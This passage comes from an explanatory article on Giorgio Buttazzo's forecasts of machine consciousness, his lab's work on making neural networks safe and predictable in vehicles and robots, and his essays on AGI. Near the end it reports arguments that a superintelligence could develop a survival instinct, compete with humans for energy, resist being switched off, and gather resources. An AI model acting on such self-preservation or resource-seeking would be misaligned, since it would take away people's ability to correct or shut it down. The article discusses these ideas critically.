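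Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which has nearly 159,000 processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each, reached about 5 million gigabytes in 2020. Using a supercomputer instead of a PC now brings the date forward by about 75 years. Buttazzo had foreseen the objection that PCs are not the most powerful computers, but he thought that using other machines would make a difference of only a few years.

Mistakes about the brain make much less difference, because a tenfold error moves the date by only four years. Scientists now think the brain has about 86 billion neurons, less than a tenth of Buttazzo's figure. With 1,000 connections each, that would bring his date forward to about 2024. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Tononi put the number of connections at "a couple hundred trillion", a fifth of Buttazzo's number, which would make the date 2026.

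Knowing what to store is harder. Holmes pointed out that real neurons, unlike artificial ones, do not simply add up their inputs. The exact timing of the signals matters, as do hormones and other kinds of cell. If each connection needed a thousand times as much memory, the formula would give a date only 12 years later, but more memory would not help anyone who didn't know how the connections worked.

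Memory may have little to do with it, as the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. By 1986, scientists had mapped its 302 neurons and about 6,000 chemical connections. At 5 bytes each, the connections would fit into 30 kilobytes, less than many home computers had in the 1980s. Yet Koch and Tononi wrote in 2008 that there was still no working model of the worm's nervous system.

### Searle, mice and the wrong kind of computer

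In 2008 Buttazzo replied to the Chinese room, the best-known argument against thinking computers, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions for answering questions in Chinese. Questions come in through a slot, and the person follows the instructions and passes out answers that a Chinese speaker outside finds sensible. The person still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same instructions as a program does nothing more than this person does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

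Buttazzo replied that the argument would also apply to the brain, since no neuron understands what it is doing but the person does. In the same way, perhaps the whole room understands Chinese even though the person inside does not. Searle had already answered a reply of this kind in 1980. He argued that if the person memorized all the instructions and worked without the room, the system would contain only the person, who would still not know Chinese. Buttazzo did not discuss that answer. Searle also agreed that brains are physical machines that think, and denied only that running a program is enough for thinking.

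Buttazzo himself reasoned rather like Searle about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that it just applies rules and does not understand its moves any more than a television understands its pictures. He could say that Deep Blue was too simple or had the wrong organisation to understand, but he would then have to explain when following rules becomes understanding.

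Buttazzo's date for machine consciousness assumes that a brain becomes conscious only at human complexity, because simpler brains did not seem to produce conscious thought. Many scientists disagree, which casts doubt on the date. Koch and Tononi wrote that monkeys, dogs and mice are conscious, and in 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers declared in New York that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds.

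A mouse has about 70 million neurons. On Buttazzo's assumptions, simulating its brain would take about 350 gigabytes of memory. His formula gives 2012 as the year computers would have that much, and a single large server can now hold it. If mice are conscious, his necessary condition is no longer much help in predicting when a conscious machine might arrive. Buttazzo used "conscious" and "self-aware" as if they meant the same thing. If he meant only self-awareness, the ability to think about oneself, this objection may not apply, because mice may not have that ability.

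The number of neurons may be the wrong measure. Koch and Tononi noted that the cerebellum contains more neurons than any other part of the brain, but damage to it does not affect consciousness. They thought consciousness depends on integration. A digital camera with a million light sensors can record an enormous number of different images, but each sensor works independently, so cutting the chip into pieces would not change what any of them does. The parts of the brain that produce consciousness constantly affect one another, and separating them would do great damage. IIT expresses integration as a quantity, Φ (phi), which measures how much information a system generates as a whole.

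In 2008 Koch and Tononi agreed with Buttazzo that a conscious machine was possible in principle, but they later disagreed with him about what kind of machine it could be. In 2015 they argued that a conventional computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. Under IIT, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a machine affect one another, not on what its program represents. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the wiring stays the same whether the computer is simulating a brain or adding numbers. A machine with brain-like physical connections might be conscious, even if it were made of silicon.

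This contradicts Buttazzo's claim that a sequential computer could be conscious, and his essays, which are older, don't address it. But this objection is only as strong as IIT, which many scientists reject. In 2025 a large group of critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT is unscientific. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal with a paper that the Cirelli-Tononi Lab lists as "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness? A clash of two paradigms". That same year, a large set of experiments comparing IIT with a rival theory produced results that challenged both.

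## What has he done and said about AI since deep learning?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. It spread quickly after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, and cut the winning error rate by about ten percentage points. Buttazzo's group began publishing on these networks in 2018. Since then he has worked on making them safe enough for cars, trains and robots, and has written about what might happen if machines become more intelligent than people.

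### Why a neural network is hard to put in a car

A car that finds pedestrians with a neural network needs each result in time to brake. Buttazzo co-wrote *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), which explains why the usual hardware makes this difficult. Many networks run on graphics processors, which manufacturers design to be fast on average. The time a network takes varies a lot from one run to the next, and even more when several networks compete for the same memory.

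A network may also fail on anything unlike the examples it learned from, such as a mattress lying in the road. This is a particular problem on railways, where obstacles on the track are so rare that few pictures of them exist. That is presumably why the ReTiS Lab's publication list includes several simulators and artificial datasets of railway scenes.

Since 2022, Buttazzo has co-written about ten papers on attacks that fool neural networks. Some attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong, but the network makes a mistake. Others put a printed patch or a specially shaped object in the street. One paper, from 2024, compares ways of building networks whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. If such a network scores "stop sign" above every other label by a wide enough margin, no small alteration can change its answer,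 and an engineer can calculate how small the alteration has to be. This guarantee doesn't help much against a patch, which changes part of the picture a great deal.

### From an open problem to a design

Buttazzo, Daniel Casini and Alessandro Biondi presented the subject at a 2018 seminar on unsolved scheduling problems in Barcelona and won the prize for the best open problem. Two years later, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues proposed a solution in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*. Since then, the group has mostly pursued the same three goals of safety, security and predictability.

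*Can We Trust AI-Powered Real-Time Embedded Systems?*, an invited paper by Buttazzo (2022), lists adversarial attacks, hypervisors and FPGAs among its keywords. A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that divides one computer into several, so that a fault in one does not spread to the others. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory. In 2023 Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues used both a hypervisor and an FPGA in a drone that follows moving targets. The neural network ran under Linux in one half of the computer, and the control software ran under a small real-time operating system in the other.

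In a commentary, Buttazzo (2024) described a vision system that splits a neural network into stages so that urgent work can interrupt it between them. His "Toward predictable AI-based real-time systems" followed in 2025 in *Real-Time Systems*, the journal he used to edit, in an issue meant as a roadmap for the field. The issue's contents, listed on researchr, a database of computer science papers, also include "The advantage of the GPU as a real-time AI accelerator" by Joshua Bakita and James Anderson. Judging by its title, they may not share the Pisa group's low opinion of graphics processors.

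### Cutting networks into pieces

*Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*, by Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues, won the award in Saint-Malo in 2026. A DPU is a processor that AMD designed for neural networks and that engineers can load onto an FPGA. The group put three DPU cores on one chip and found several problems with AMD's software. It assigns networks to the cores in rotation, however busy each core is. Each core takes requests in order of arrival and finishes one before it starts the next. All three cores also share one memory, so a network's running time depends on what the other cores are doing.

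Much of AMD's software is closed, so the group worked around it. To send a network to a particular core, they first loaded tiny dummy networks until AMD's rotation reached that core. They cut each network into two, three or four pieces so that a more urgent network could run between them. They also added a circuit that gives each core a third of the memory traffic. A core that uses up its share must wait for the next period, much as a task waits when it exhausts its budget under Linux's version of Buttazzo's bandwidth server.

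They measured three image-recognition networks, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, whose longest running times were 286, 180 and 52 ms. Suppose all three run on one core and SqueezeNet is the urgent one. Under AMD's rule, SqueezeNet may have to wait for both of the others, so its answer can take 517 ms. If each network is split into two pieces and SqueezeNet has priority, it waits for at most one piece of another network, the longest of which takes 222 ms. Its own two pieces take up to 77 ms, so the answer comes within 299 ms. Splitting ResNet-50 into four pieces hardly shortens the wait, because one of them still takes 211 ms.

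Aromolo and colleagues tested the method with six networks and random sets of 4 to 12 tasks, using 500 sets at each level of load. They checked the deadlines by calculation and by running the tasks on the board. With six or more tasks, every version of their method handled far more sets than AMD's software. With four tasks, AMD's software sometimes did better than the versions with three or four pieces, because each cut adds some running time. The version with two pieces usually worked best.

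All these calculations depend on the longest running times, which are their weak point. The group measured these times over 10,000 runs while other circuits flooded the memory with requests. The test was severe, but a slower run remains possible, and nobody outside AMD can calculate a true limit without the details of the DPU. The networks were also slow, because the group used a small, low-power DPU. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in the time ResNet-50 needs to process one picture.

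### A second controller

To handle answers that arrive on time but are wrong, the group uses the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others proposed in 1994 for trying out new controllers on dangerous machines. A fast but unproven controller normally runs the machine. When a monitor detects danger, it hands control to a simpler controller that engineers understand well.

Nesti and colleagues used a neural network as the unproven controller and treated it as untrustworthy from the start. They ran it under Linux in one half of a computer, with the monitor and the simple controller in the other half. Accelerat, the lab's spin-off, where three of the seven authors work, makes the hypervisor that separates the halves, so this was not an independent test of the hypervisor.

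Their first machine was a pole standing on the end of a motor-driven arm, which has to keep moving to stop the pole from falling. The monitor takes the angles of the pole and the arm and the speeds at which they are changing, written together as *x*, and computes one number:

instability = *x*ᵀ*Px*

*P* is a table of fixed weights used to compute a number that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced. While the number is below 1, the simple controller should always be able to keep the pole from falling. The simple controller therefore takes over at 1 and returns control to the network only when the number has fallen to 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When the pole received a hard push, the network made matters worse, and the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole.

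The slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.976 ms, just under the 4 ms limit. If the network's answer is late, the monitor detects this and can still switch. In principle, a single bad command could also move the pole too far to recover before the monitor's next check. The group knew that predicting one step ahead would prevent this, but they left the prediction out because computing time was short and they had never seen such a failure.

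The second machine was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor in the laboratory. Its monitor used distances from a laser scanner. As the rover neared a wall, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and stopped it if it got very close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command reached it within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, the group doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover slowed where it had to and still reached the end of the corridor.

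The rover's network received only three distances, so the test doesn't show how well the design copes with adversarial examples or strange objects in a camera image. Danger was also easy to define in the corridor, and stopping was always safe, which isn't true for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Human-level machines by 2030

While his group was working on these problems, Buttazzo returned to writing about the future of AI. In April 2023 he looked back on his early consciousness article in *Mondo Digitale*, in a piece whose title translates as "Artificial consciousness: implications for humanity". In August he published a longer argument in English, *Rise of artificial general intelligence* (Buttazzo, 2023).

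He began from the idea that technology grows exponentially, citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Using estimates by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, he drew a curve on which machines pass one animal after another in intelligence. If growth continues at the same rate, they reach human level around 2030. Buttazzo calls this moment the singularity. Kurzweil, who popularized the word, uses it for a later and larger change that he expects in 2045.

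Buttazzo's own history of neural networks in the same essay includes two "winters" when research stalled, one that began after 1969 and lasted more than ten years and another around the end of the century. Chips kept improving throughout, so better chips alone did not produce steady progress in AI.

He also listed his 2001 article among the predictions of a singularity around 2030. That date came from his memory calculation and concerned only a necessary condition for machine consciousness, but by 2023 he was using it as a forecast of machine intelligence. Machines may still match people around 2030, but that would not make the calculation valid.

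He then argued that the singularity "could be delayed by some years", to between 2040 and 2050, because networks react unpredictably to situations that their training hardly covered, attackers can fool them, and governments will probably regulate them as they regulate genetic engineering. For these dates he cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machines by about then. But the researchers were making their own forecasts, not estimating a delay to a 2030 singularity. In his conclusion, Buttazzo returned to "around 2030" without accounting for the delay. His laboratory works on the network flaws he named, so he had good reason to take them seriously.

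### Extinction or immortality

Buttazzo expected machines to keep improving after they match us. They would already be faster than people, have larger memories, and be able to share what they learn almost instantly. He cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a very intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Buttazzo compared the resulting gap to the one between chimpanzees and people. We could never follow the thoughts of a machine one step above us, and we would be like ants to a machine three steps above us.

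Buttazzo argued that a superintelligence would need energy, as humans do, and that living things coexist peacefully only when there is enough for everyone. He argued that humans would have almost no chance in a contest with it, and that they could not safely unplug it because transport, food and power would by then all depend on intelligent machines.

He put the world's energy use in 2021 at "about 175 billion kWh", which is less than Italy's electricity consumption alone. The correct figure is about 175 trillion kWh, a thousand times larger. The mistake barely affects his argument, which depends only on growing demand and a limited supply. A better objection is that the Earth receives about as much energy from the sun in an hour as humanity uses in a year. Buttazzo could answer that exponential growth would use up even that. If machines started with as much energy as we use now and doubled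 it every year, after about 13 years they would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Buttazzo thought that a superintelligence that becomes self-aware could develop a survival instinct, which would give it a reason for conflict. But in the same essay he wrote that human-level intelligence need not bring consciousness, and without consciousness this reason disappears. Bostrom, whom he cites on other points, argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and collect resources, whether or not it is conscious, because both help it reach the goal.

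Buttazzo's solution is for people to merge with the machines. Pacemakers and brain implants already repair the body, and future implants could add memory or new senses. Surgeons might then replace neurons one by one with artificial ones until the whole brain is digital. A person could then keep backup copies of it and so escape death, as Buttazzo had hoped in his earlier essays.

Buttazzo was wrong to think that scientists had already mapped in detail the connections between neurons in a human brain. They finished the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, only in 2024. A deeper problem comes from his own view that nobody can check whether another mind is conscious. If he is right, moving into a digital brain, which he calls immortality, could end a person's existence without anyone noticing, because nobody could check whether the person was still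 there or the machine only behaved like them.

Buttazzo presented extinction and immortality as the only two outcomes, though he called them extreme. He gave no argument against the possibilities in between. His remark about plentiful resources suggests one: machines and people could have enough energy and leave each other alone. People might also keep machines below the dangerous level, or some people might merge with machines while others refuse. He acknowledged that many would not want to become synthetic, but did not discuss what would happen to them.

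He rejected a ban on AI research because he expected it to drive the work underground, where the results would be less predictable and more dangerous. His worry has some merit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui secretly edited the genes of human embryos despite rules against it. But the most powerful AI systems need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than embryo editing. Buttazzo also believed that nobody can stop technological evolution, which is compatible with his earlier remark that regulation might delay it. A delay of ten or twenty years would be valuable if people used it to make the machines safer.

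### Jobs and rules for robots

The jobs Buttazzo considered at risk include those of drivers, lawyers, doctors, surgeons and programmers. He included surgeons because he expects the robots they now steer to make better decisions than they do. He worried about the speed of the job losses rather than the losses themselves, since technology has always destroyed jobs and created more new ones. Lamplighters disappeared, for example, and pilots and web designers came later. He wanted governments to plan 10 or 20 years ahead.

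The comfort he took from history conflicts with his own forecast. In the past, new jobs went to people because machines could not do them. If machines match us in all activities around 2030, as he predicted, they will be able to do the new jobs too.

He was more cautious about robot ethics. He examined the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, which begin with the rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and found them too vague to program. Counting lives doesn't work either, since a robot that maximises human happiness might take organs from one healthy person to save five. Even a good traffic rule can lead to a death, because a car that never crosses a double line will hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by crossing it.

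The alternative is to let a robot learn ethics from examples. But the examples may contain people's prejudices, and nobody can easily tell what the robot has learned, because the knowledge is spread over millions of numbers. Buttazzo did not choose between the two methods. He thought robots would need common sense, and that philosophers and computer scientists would have to work on it together.

### Consciousness, twenty years on

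*Rise of artificial general intelligence* has much less about consciousness than his earlier essays. Buttazzo still thought that self-awareness might emerge in a sufficiently complex machine, but he now separated it clearly from intelligence, which we can test from outside. He still held that nobody can observe consciousness from outside, so at present nobody can verify it in a machine.

As a practical substitute, he suggested something like Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which we would accept a machine as self-aware if it convinced us in specific tests. One problem is that a machine may convince some people and not others, as in a case the essay describes. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine talked with LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, and announced that it was sentient, but hardly anyone else was convinced. Buttazzo did not say whether he thought Lemoine was right.

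Scientia published a version for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence and a Crossroads for Humanity*, in July 2024. It repeats the date of about 2030 and the choice between extinction and immortality, but leaves out the possible delay to 2040–2050. Buttazzo's publication list has no later essay on AGI or consciousness. Its forthcoming items include a chapter with Federico Aromolo on trustworthy AI for real-time systems.
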